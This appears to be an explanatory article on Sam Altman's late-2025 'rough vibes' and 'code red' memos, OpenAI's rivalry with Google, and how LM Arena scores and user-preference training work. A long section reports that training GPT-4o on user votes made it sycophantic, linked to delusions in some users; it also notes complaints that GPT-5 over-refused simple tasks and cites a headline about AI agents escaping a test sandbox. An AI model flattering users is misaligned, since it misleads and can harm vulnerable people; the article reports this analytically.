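# Sam Altman's "rough vibes" and "code red" memos to OpenAI staff in late 2025

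## OpenAI and Google before the memos

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In late 2025 he sent staff two memos about competition, chiefly from Google, and both leaked to the press. In the "rough vibes" memo, written in October, he warned that Google's progress in AI would make the coming months uncomfortable. The technology news site The Information broke that story on 20 November, in Palazzolo's *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* (2025). In the "code red" memo, a Slack message sent on 1 December, Altman ordered staff to put the quality of ChatGPT ahead of other projects. No outlet appears to have published either memo in full, so the public knows their wording only from press reports.

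### Google's code red of 2022

Google had earlier declared a "code red" of its own over competition from OpenAI. Before ChatGPT, most people in the field regarded Google as the leader in AI research, for reasons Goldman (2025) recalls in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design underneath every modern large language model, and since 2014 the company had owned DeepMind, the London laboratory whose programs beat the world champion at Go and predicted how proteins fold. But Google had no chatbot on the market when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

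Google reacted within weeks. On 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times story that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search business. *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, 9to5Google's summary of the Times story, said that management had declared the emergency and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of numerous groups so that they could build AI products. A later Times story, summarized in ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, attributed the code red to Pichai personally and said he had called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cited Bloomberg's sources as saying that every major Google service with more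 than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

Pichai told a Times podcast in 2023, "I did not issue a code red", but allowed that other people had probably sent emails announcing one. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* reproduces the exchange. Goldman's December 2025 headline, in which Altman does what Pichai had done three years before, therefore slightly oversimplifies the history. Google did reorganize in a hurry, but who called it a code red remains in dispute.

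Google released its answer to ChatGPT, a chatbot called Bard, in March 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. Pichai has since attributed the delay to Google's greater "reputational risk", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. The early products partly bore out that worry. Goldman reports that Google admitted it had "missed the mark" after its first Gemini models produced ahistorical images, and that the AI summaries in Google Search told people to eat glue and rocks.

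### OpenAI's lead and how companies train models

OpenAI led the industry for most of the next three years. ChatGPT stayed well ahead in users throughout, but OpenAI's lead in model ability was less secure. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at a little over three months. A model can lose first place to a newer one from the same company, so a short stay doesn't necessarily mean that a rival took the lead.

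GPT-4 and o1 are also different kinds of model, and the difference comes up in both memos. Developers build a language model in phases. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment in a vast body of text and other data. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and many general skills. The process ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a disappointing run is expensive to repeat. OpenAI reportedly lagged in pretraining in 2025.

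A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, then adjust it toward the answers that people or other programs rate higher in comparisons. Post-training largely sets a chatbot's tone and what it will refuse to do. Developers can change a chatbot's manner by repeating this phase on the same pretrained model. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model before GPT-5, partly on feedback from ordinary users.

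A reasoning model, such as o1, is trained further on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. This training rewards correct results, and the model learns to work through a problem at length in writing before it replies. It does better on hard problems as a result, but every question takes longer and uses more computing power.

### GPT-5, Nano Banana and Gemini 3

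OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had compared its creation to the Manhattan Project. It combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model and used a router to choose between them based on the question. The router failed for some hours on launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 look much less capable than it was. OpenAI had also removed its older models from the standard version of ChatGPT without warning. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and OpenAI soon restored that model for paying subscribers. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* described the rollout as "bumpy" and quoted users who called the new model "the lobotomization of GPT-4o".

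GPT-5's test results were a real advance. Epoch AI's index puts it at 150.0, compared with 147.1 for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 and 146.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model that summer. People complained more about the product, its personality and the inflated expectations than about the model's underlying ability.

Later that month Google released an image generator and editor that became popular under its nickname, Nano Banana. It took first place for image editing on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' blind votes. In a version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from that autumn, Nano Banana scored 1342 after more than eight million votes, and OpenAI's image model scored 1159.

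Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, seven months after Gemini 2.5 and less than a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (Fortune, 2025). It was the first Gemini model that Google put into its search engine on the day of release. Pichai's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, listed first places on several tests. Gemini 3 Pro, the first version released, scored 37.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

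Companies choose which results to include in their launch posts, so outside measurements are stronger evidence. VentureBeat reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro 73 points on its own index, the highest of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been ninth with 60, and Google had never led the index before. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* ranks the model first of the 147 that Epoch AI tracked at the time. Some of the figures comparing Gemini 3 Pro directly with GPT-5.1 come from *Sam Altman's Code Red*, a thread on the Motley Fool's investor forum that quotes a comparison by the software company Vellum and a list of LM Arena scores.

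| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.9% | 88.1% | Vellum, in *Sam Altman's Code Red* |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 31.1% | 17.6% | Vellum, in *Sam Altman's Code Red* |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 153.4 | 149.8 | Epoch AI |
| LM Arena, text | 1492 | 1461 | *Sam Altman's Code Red* |

The size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead varies considerably from row to row. On the visual puzzles it nearly doubled GPT-5.1's score. On Epoch AI's index the uncertainty ranges overlap, at about 151 to 160 for Gemini 3 Pro and 147 to 156 for GPT-5.1. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said of his switch to Gemini 3, "I'm not going back", a remark that Axios listed among Altman's troubles.

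### How LM Arena turns votes into scores

LM Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, measures which models' answers people prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. Only after the vote does the site show the models' names, so a famous name cannot influence it.

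The site converts these votes into a ranking with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model gets a single score, and the method assumes that the difference between two scores settles how often one model beats the other. A computer then finds the set of scores under which the actual votes are most probable. For two models A and B, with "gap" standing for A's score minus B's, the formula is:

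P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which applies the same method to Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side and leaves out "both are bad" votes. The overall level of the scores is arbitrary. Arena says it multiplies the raw scores by 400 and adds 1000 to make them resemble chess ratings, which doesn't affect the predictions.

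In the table, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.1 on text by 31 points, 1492 to 1461. That gap implies that voters would prefer Gemini's answer in about 54% of blind comparisons, with ties split evenly (1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)) ≈ 0.54). The scores come from a forum post, which is weak evidence for exact figures, although it cites an archived copy of the leaderboard. Using the 1501 that Google announced for Gemini 3 Pro at launch would change the result only slightly, to a gap of 40 points and a share of 56%. Nano Banana's lead over OpenAI's image model was much larger, at 183 points, and implies that voters preferred its edits about 74% of the time.

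The leaderboard also shows that Google had caught up in text before Gemini 3. In that autumn's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1451 points and GPT-5 had 1437, which implies a 52% to 48% split of votes between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first rank in text with three other models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4.5, while GPT-5 came first in the separate ranking for building websites. Pichai wrote in the launch post that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped LM Arena for more than six months. That lead was probably interrupted, since the forum thread's list for August 2025 has GPT-5 six points ahead.

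Arena scores have weaknesses. The data do not identify voters, and one person may vote many times. Critics object that a company can test several unreleased versions on the site and publish only the best. Arena puts the resulting advantage at about 11 points after 50 such trials and 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new votes come in. Arena has an interest in playing down the problem, but even a lasting 11-point advantage would account for only about a third of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found from 1.8 million votes that the scoring formula also fits some pairs of models badly. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. This affects comparisons of GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 much more than comparisons between Google's and OpenAI's models.

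### Users and money in late 2025

A 54% share of blind votes would not by itself move many people from one chatbot to another, and ChatGPT remained the larger service. Goldman gives 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. The gap is wider than it looks, because someone who opens an app once in four weeks counts toward its monthly total but only one of the four weekly totals. A service with 650 million monthly users could average anywhere from about 160 million a week, if each user came in only one week, to 650 million, if everyone came every week. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been at least 800 million and was probably well above it. Google also reached people outside the Gemini app. Pichai put the monthly audience for the AI summaries in its search engine at two billion.

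Google's clearest advantage was money. OpenAI had gone from almost no revenue in 2022 to a projected $13 billion in 2025, according to Palazzolo, and investors had recently valued it at $500 billion. It also expected to burn through more than $100 billion over the following years. Axios put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments, mainly for data centers and their chips, at $1.4 trillion, more than a hundred times that year's projected revenue. OpenAI could meet them only if its revenue kept growing very fast and investors kept providing capital.

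Google could pay for much of its AI work out of its existing business. Palazzolo reported that Google had generated more than $70 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, over the previous four quarters. That was more than five times OpenAI's projected revenue for the year. Some of Google's income came from renting servers to customers, including OpenAI.

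## The "rough vibes" memo: what it said and when it was written

In the "rough vibes" memo, Altman warned staff about Google but also said most of the company's researchers should keep working on longer-term goals. He wrote it weeks before Google released Gemini 3. Palazzolo and a colleague, Erin Woo, first reported it two days after the release. Many later writers mistook the memo for a response to the new model, probably because the leak and the launch happened in the same week.

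### Altman's words and the reporters' judgements

In the memo's most quoted line, Altman wrote that Google's recent progress in AI could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company". He may have meant slower sales or harder fundraising, but this is not clear from the published quotations. Palazzolo, paraphrasing Altman, adds that he expected OpenAI to come out ahead.

According to the reporters, OpenAI researchers had heard about a new Google AI, and Google's way of developing it seemed to have overtaken their own. Altman himself wrote that "we know we have some work to do but we are catching up fast". He then warned, "I expect the vibes out there to be rough for a bit." "Out there" suggests that he was thinking of opinion outside the company. He was more confident about OpenAI's main product: "ChatGPT is AI to most people, and I expect that to continue."

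He also wrote that Google had "been doing excellent work recently", especially in pretraining, according to The Decoder. eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* adds "in every aspect" to the quotation, as does Wallstreetcn's *Ultraman internal letter exposed* (2025), an English version of a Chinese summary of the story. Wallstreetcn's quotations were translated from English into Chinese and back, which also turned "Altman" into "Ultraman" in the headline, so the extra words may be a translator's. Wallstreetcn is useful for the order and substance of the memo, but not for its exact wording.

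Altman wanted OpenAI to concentrate on "very ambitious bets" rather than drop its research to chase Google, even if the bets left the company "temporarily behind in the current regime", as The Decoder quotes him. By "regime" he probably meant the present way of building models. Wallstreetcn lists two of the bets, which were training new models on AI-generated data and improving post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from good or bad marks for its answers.

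Some accounts add a third bet, automating AI research. The Rundown AI, a daily newsletter, includes it in Altman's list, while The Decoder says only that it was likely among the bets. Wallstreetcn's summary describes it as something Altman had discussed privately and publicly, so he may not have named it in the memo.

Altman argued that OpenAI was strong enough to take these risks. "We have built enough strength as a company to weather great models shipping elsewhere", he wrote, according to *Sam Altman's Internal Memo Sparks Panic Inside OpenAI* (Amin, 2025). He called it "critically important" that most of the research team stay focused on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Toward the end he complained that OpenAI had to be the best research lab, infrastructure company and product company all at once, but he said he "wouldn't trade positions with any other company."

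The gloomier statements in the original story are the reporters' own. Palazzolo wrote that Altman's comments showed OpenAI's technological lead over Google and Anthropic had narrowed, and that its domination was "teetering". The evidence came from outside the memo. Anthropic seemed likely to earn more than OpenAI that year from selling developers and businesses direct access to its models. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini in usage and revenue was shrinking. Public-market investors had also begun to doubt that OpenAI's growth could make up for the cash it expected to burn.

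Altman's phrase "catching up" implies that OpenAI was behind. But the published quotations show him conceding only that Google was ahead in one part of model development and that OpenAI had work to do there, which is narrower than the reporters' conclusion. Some retellings lost this distinction. Amin, for example, says Altman acknowledged Anthropic's rapid progress and the advantage Google gains from its size, but quotes him on neither point. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on the original story.

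### Why pretraining worried OpenAI

In a newsletter after the launch, The Information attributed Gemini 3's quality specifically to better pretraining and suggested that this might worry Altman most. It reported that many researchers see pretraining as the key to generalization, a model's ability to handle subjects and information missing from its training data. A model that generalizes well might one day help find a cure for a disease that nobody yet knows how to cure.

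The link is plausible because pretraining covers nearly every subject, and the most efficient way to predict such varied text well is to learn patterns that hold across many subjects. Post-training uses much narrower material, so it can make a model much better at the chosen tasks without improving it as much at others.

In an introduction published after the "code red" memo, The Information wrote that OpenAI had been having difficulties for 12 months. The most specific account of them comes from Wallstreetcn, which reported that before GPT-5's release, OpenAI employees found that changes to pretraining worked while the model was small but stopped working as it grew.

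That kind of failure is expensive. A company can't afford to test every idea at full size, so researchers train small models with and without a change, keep the changes that help, and assume that the benefit will carry over to a large model. If it doesn't, they can no longer use small experiments to decide what to build, and they may learn that a change is useless only after paying for a much larger run.

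These problems reportedly pushed OpenAI toward reasoning models. That work was productive, but it didn't fix the weakness in pretraining, because a reasoning model starts out as a pretrained one. A competitor with better pretraining can add reasoning training too, and it starts with a stronger model.

Google had also struggled with pretraining, and its breakthrough surprised many AI researchers. The Decoder concluded that pretraining could still give a company an advantage, even though it had seemed to be reaching its limits. In an interview summarized by TBPN Digest (2025), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI still saw significant room for improvement in pretraining, but he gave no details.

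The 2025 reports relied heavily on unnamed sources. Altman later confirmed their main point, telling Time magazine that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). That remark did not confirm the story about GPT-5.

### Shallotpeat

OpenAI's reported remedy was a new language model code-named Shallotpeat. According to Wallstreetcn, Altman assured employees in October that the company would make progress in the coming months, including releasing the model. An unnamed person familiar with the project said that in developing Shallotpeat, OpenAI aimed to fix bugs that had appeared during pretraining.

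The Decoder guessed that the name may be a joke about raising a model in poor soil, since shallots grow badly in peat. The soil would stand for OpenAI's pretraining methods and data.

If the source meant "bugs" literally, the problem was mistakes in the software or data, which a company can find and correct. A training method that stops helping at large sizes is harder to fix because the company needs a new idea. Altman's "catching up fast" fits bugs better, but the 2025 reports don't establish which problem OpenAI faced, and it may have faced both.

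### How the memo's date shifted

Altman wrote the memo in October. On 20 November, Palazzolo reported that Altman had addressed colleagues "last month" and that the memo "foreshadowed" the launch of Gemini 3. The Information repeated "last month" in its weekend newsletter a few days later, and The Rundown AI also gave the correct date. No outlet appears to have given the exact day, so the memo could have been written 18 to 48 days before Gemini 3's release on 18 November.

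Altman wrote the memo in October, before Gemini 3 launched, so he was acting on what his researchers had heard about Google's work, not on the model's launch-day test scores or reception. He predicted a rough period ahead. The memo is a sign that OpenAI took Google's advance seriously before the public could measure it.

Even The Information, which broke the story, helped blur the order of events. Its newsletter on pretraining said that Google's breakthrough with Gemini 3 had "lit a fire under" Altman and mentioned his warning to staff in the same sentence, implying that the launch came first. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman: Google Gemini 3 Poses 'Economic Headwinds' for OpenAI* substitutes the new model for the "recent progress" that Altman actually wrote about. LatestLY, an Indian news site, gave both versions in one paragraph, linking the "rough vibes" to Gemini 3's launch and then adding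 that Altman had reportedly drafted the memo before the release.

By December the wrong date was common. TBPN Digest put the "rough vibes" message in November. The Daily Upside, a financial newsletter, also did, adding that the memo "went out just as Google launched" Gemini 3. On 2 December Fortune wrote that Altman had sent it "last week", which is impossible because the press had reported the memo on 20 November, four days before that week began. These writers may have mistaken the date of the leak for the date of the memo.

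Later coverage merged the two memos into one. On 17 December Fortune described a single "code red" memo in which Altman braced his team for "rough vibes" and economic headwinds. *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Shows the Power of Perceptions in the AI Race* likewise went straight from the emergency order to his sentence about the vibes, without indicating that he had written it much earlier. The memos were written at least a month apart, and merging them hides a change in Altman's emphasis. In October he told most of his researchers to stay focused on superintelligence despite short-term competition, but in December he told staff to put ChatGPT's quality first.

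### The phrase "rough vibes" and the forecast of single-digit growth

The phrase "rough vibes" is a shortening of the memo's "I expect the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", and it seems to have come from a headline. It doesn't appear in any published quotation from the memo. Palazzolo's author page at The Information lists the story as "Altman Memo Forecasts 'Rough Vibes' Due to Resurgent Google". When The Information (2025) posted the story on Bluesky, it had a different headline, which included "Economic Headwinds" and "Catching Up". The story's web address, which The Information gave on a podcast page the next day, matches the Bluesky headline.

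Other outlets then treated "rough vibes" as Altman's exact words. eWeek introduced the phrase with "as he put it". The shortening is mostly harmless, but it drops "out there" and "for a bit", which showed that he meant the mood outside the company and expected it to be temporary. Accordingly, *OpenAI's "Rough Vibes"*, a post on the blog of the agency Winsome Marketing, said Altman had used the phrase to describe the company's current position.

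A more serious distortion concerns revenue. On 22 November LatestLY, citing The Information, reported that Altman had warned that OpenAI's revenue growth might fall to single digits by 2026. Winsome Marketing gave a range of 5% to 10% and blamed weaker demand from businesses and fading excitement about AI. The technology site WinBuzzer repeated the single-digit claim. Neither LatestLY nor Winsome Marketing quotes a sentence from Altman to support it, and Winsome Marketing names no source.

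The forecast does not appear in the reposted text of Palazzolo's story or in Wallstreetcn's summary, which follows the story down to the memo's closing lines and covers OpenAI's finances at some length. The story is also hard to reconcile with the forecast. Palazzolo reported that investors were asking whether OpenAI's "unprecedented revenue growth", including the growth it projected, would be enough to cover its future spending. That question makes little sense about a company that expects to grow by 5% or 10%.

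The 10% growth figure is also implausible, because growth at that rate on the $13 billion projected for 2025 would have added only $1.3 billion in 2026, far less than OpenAI planned to spend. A forecast that low would have meant a crisis, and reporters who had seen it would be unlikely to have led with "temporary" headwinds. The claim has no known source in the memo and should not count as something Altman told his staff.

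## The "code red" memo: what it ordered and what followed

On 1 December 2025, Altman told OpenAI's staff to improve ChatGPT and delay several other projects. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT", he wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), which summarizes reports in The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg also covered the memo, citing people familiar with the matter.

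### What Altman ordered

The outlets agree on the main order but describe its goals differently. The Journal reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, and to answer a wider range of questions, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. The Information also included image generation among the goals, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Bloomberg reported that Altman called for a "surge" but didn't say exactly which fixes should come first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

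These accounts are partly compatible, since Altman could have asked for speed without telling engineers how to achieve it. But a week later the Journal reported that he had named "better use of user signals" as a top priority, so he gave more direction than Bloomberg's account suggests. The Information and the Journal both cited the memo itself, which makes them better sources for its contents.

The "wider range of questions" may partly mean fewer refusals. Users had complained that GPT-5 was too cautious and less helpful on simple tasks, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

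To free people for this work, Altman delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He wrote that OpenAI would not scrap these projects. On 9 December the Journal reported that he also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for eight weeks. Search Engine Land reported that the plan also included daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. Gizmodo also reported the transfers.

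Most people used ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI earned money from it through paid subscriptions, as the Associated Press (2025) noted. The delay to advertising postponed revenue from free users. OpenAI had already tested several kinds of ads, including some that would appear when people asked about shopping. But MacRumors pointed out that ads might drive users to other chatbots, which Altman was trying to prevent that month.

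Altman also promised staff a new reasoning model the following week. Gizmodo reported his claim that it beat Gemini 3, while SiliconANGLE, summarizing the Journal, said it did so in some areas.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted publicly the same Monday that online search was one of the product's biggest opportunities. He said OpenAI would focus on making ChatGPT more capable and "even more intuitive and personal". This matched the memo's emphasis on personalization.

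Altman addressed the whole company, but Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, later said that the alert affected only the ChatGPT and product research teams. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026) reports that the long-term research groups under Altman continued as before. If so, the memo didn't cancel Altman's October instruction for most researchers to stay focused on superintelligence.

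### Earlier alerts

OpenAI has three internal alert levels: yellow, orange and red, in rising order of urgency. The December code red was not the company's first, although some reports said it was. In a 16 December interview for the Big Technology podcast (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*), Altman said that OpenAI had also declared a code red early in 2025 over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and expected to declare one "once maybe twice a year for a long time" (Okemwa, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*).

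Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, confirmed that there had been earlier code reds. He told Bloomberg that the company declares one when it wants staff to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models prompted another code red, but gives no date for it.

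The Journal's 9 December article, by Sam Schechner and colleagues, also describes two code oranges. The blogger Jonathan Low reposted it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Level | Concern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Red | DeepSeek | Altman, in Okemwa |
| Spring | Orange | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | The Journal, in Low |
| October | Orange | ChatGPT's growth | The Journal, in Low |
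| 1 December | Red | ChatGPT's quality | Fox Business |

The October alert followed the success of Nano Banana, during which Google's Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Executives told staff to focus on making ChatGPT grow faster. That campaign began in the same month as the "rough vibes" memo, and Altman made it more urgent in December.

### How user signals became training data

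According to the Journal, Altman wrote that OpenAI's first priority was to improve its models through "better use of user signals". For example, he said that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena".

OpenAI had a method for this, which staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI then trained a language model to predict those choices. "You are training a language model to copy the users", a person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal.

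The Journal gives no formula for LUPO. In the usual version of this technique, the predicting model, called a reward model, scores a possible answer to a question. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the users' recorded choices as closely as possible. The usual formula is the one behind LM Arena's scores, with e^(−gap) in place of 10^(−gap/400). Unlike LM Arena, which gives each AI model one score, a reward model can score any answer, including one that no person has seen.

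During post-training, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The person who described the method to the Journal said developers could put the copied preferences into their algorithm and "max out the score". OpenAI then checked the results with its own side-by-side tests, and staff called the resulting figure the "win rate".

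Maximizing the score can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 55% of users choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55. A chatbot trained only to maximize that score will flatter people nearly every time, rather than 55% of the time, because the flattering answer always scores higher. Developers can limit the effect by combining several kinds of score and by restricting how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point.

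Users' choices are also limited evidence of quality. A user often picks an answer within seconds and may not know enough to spot a mistake. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may prefer the answer that praises it, and learn only months later that the critical answer was right. Professional evaluators can check facts and consider longer-term effects, but they are slower and more expensive.

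Before releasing GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, OpenAI trained some versions of it heavily on user signals. People who worked on the model told the Journal that these versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena, it did far better than the company had expected.

The method also increased ChatGPT's daily active users, according to OpenAI's internal counts. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". The Journal gives no figure, but the effect is plausible, since OpenAI was training the chatbot to give answers that people liked.

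These results affect what a high rank on LM Arena would have meant. The leaderboard and LUPO both rely on people choosing between two answers, so training on user signals is close to training for the leaderboard. A top rank could show that people liked OpenAI's answers, but the company would still need other tests to show that the model was better at science or reasoning. A vote after a short exchange is also little evidence of how using a chatbot for months affects people.

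### GPT-4o's sycophancy

Some OpenAI employees warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe. But engineers kept using those signals in later GPT-4o updates because the model had done so well with users, according to the Journal. In spring 2025 the company declared its code orange over sycophancy.

The consequences reported by then included delusions or mania in some people who used the chatbot for long periods. A few came to believe that they were talking to God or to a conscious machine. Families of users who had killed themselves or become delusional later sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. A support group told the Journal that it had collected 250 cases, most involving ChatGPT.

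The evidence that user signals contributed to the sycophancy is fairly strong. It comes from people who worked on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since said it changed its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence. It is less certain whether sycophancy causes mental illness. Some doctors think it can trigger or worsen an illness in vulnerable people, while OpenAI and others say it isn't yet clear how much chatbots contribute or whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

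OpenAI said in October 2025 that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. That figure doesn't show how many of them were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it cannot settle the question. Altman acknowledged a problem that month, saying that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using a model like GPT-4o, and that he didn't expect this to be the last such challenge.

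In response, OpenAI consulted mental health experts and sent some conversations to models that it considered safer. When it released GPT-5, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. In October it said that changes to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the share of responses that didn't fully follow its guidelines on mental health. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and it covers a broader set of problems than flattery.

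In the "code red" memo, Altman therefore returned to a kind of training data that had recently caused trouble. The Journal interpreted his instruction as a call to use more of it, and reported that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. His published words are less specific. "Better use" could mean giving users' choices more weight or filtering them more carefully. His wish to top LM Arena suggests he at least wanted to win more of these comparisons.

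An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, "multiple safety systems" and extensive testing. She said this let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. She did not say how much weight each gets, which in a method like LUPO largely determines how far the chatbot will go to please people.

Personalization, another of the memo's goals, lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about a user, and sometimes mirror the person's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates told the Journal that this may have made certain users' problems worse. A chatbot that has stored a user's false belief can bring it up again in later conversations.

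### GPT-5.2 and the end of the alert

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. The timing suggests it was the reasoning model Altman had promised. In an interview that day, Simo presented it as the leading model for everyday professional work, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Fidji Simo on GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's plan to become everyone's personal super-assistant* (2025). Kahn and colleagues wrote that the model put OpenAI back in first place on many closely watched tests.

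Some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, but executives overruled them, according to the Journal. Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its release date was not directly related to the code red, though the extra staff and attention had helped. Ten days would have been far too short to build such a model, but the code red could still have affected the last stage of work and the decision not to delay the release.

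On 16 December OpenAI released a new image model to compete with Nano Banana. Okemwa reported that it made images four times faster and followed instructions more precisely. The release addressed the image-generation goal in MacRumors' account of the memo.

OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January, after about eight weeks. Altman had promised one more model that month, with better images, more speed and a better personality. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had allowed more time than in earlier alerts because of the holidays.

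The alert lasted beyond January. In a Slack message on 6 February, OpenAI told staff to expect an updated chat model within days and said that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to Business Today (2026), citing CNBC. Growth sped up after the alert began, but OpenAI released several products in those weeks, so it is unclear how much the alert contributed. In an interview published on 11 February, Simo said she hoped another new model would let the company end the code red.

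On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which, according to Fortune (2026), could operate computers and other software by itself. The next day, the journalist Alex Heath reported in *Liz Reid on where Google Search ends and Gemini begins* (2026) that the code red was over. Makwana (2026), summarizing Heath's report in *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again*, writes that the company lifted it after the new model's release and that the code red lasted nearly four months. But 1 December to 6 March is 95 days, or a little over three months, which is more than five weeks longer than OpenAI had planned.

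### What happened to the delayed products

Advertising returned while the alert was still in force. In her February interview, Simo said that the model in ChatGPT would have no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asked about it. It would then give a neutral assessment, even if that meant criticizing the advertiser's product. She expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever".

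It is less clear what happened to the health and shopping agents. Makwana's account of the end of the alert does not mention them or Pulse. However, an OpenAI spokesperson listed making ChatGPT more proactive among the company's priorities in March. Pulse had the same purpose, so the idea behind it had become important again, whether or not OpenAI kept the product in its original form.

Sora's recovery was brief. In mid-December, during the planned pause, Disney agreed to bring its characters to OpenAI's products and invest $1 billion in the company. On 10 March, Makwana wrote that the Sora app might soon get new features. Later that month, OpenAI shut the app down and Disney's planned investment collapsed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

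The same article reports that OpenAI indefinitely shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT in late March after objections from staff, advisers and investors. Accounts of the memo's list don't mention the feature. OpenAI had announced it in October 2025 and postponed it in December. When the alert ended, the company postponed it again, saying it had higher priorities.

Altman, Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also reviewed OpenAI's projects to decide which were working, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, which carries New York Times reporting. They chose to invest in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and to build a simpler "super app" for desktop computers. In messages to staff, Simo also used the term "code red" to describe the need to catch up in areas where Anthropic and other rivals were ahead.

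## What the memos showed about OpenAI's lead

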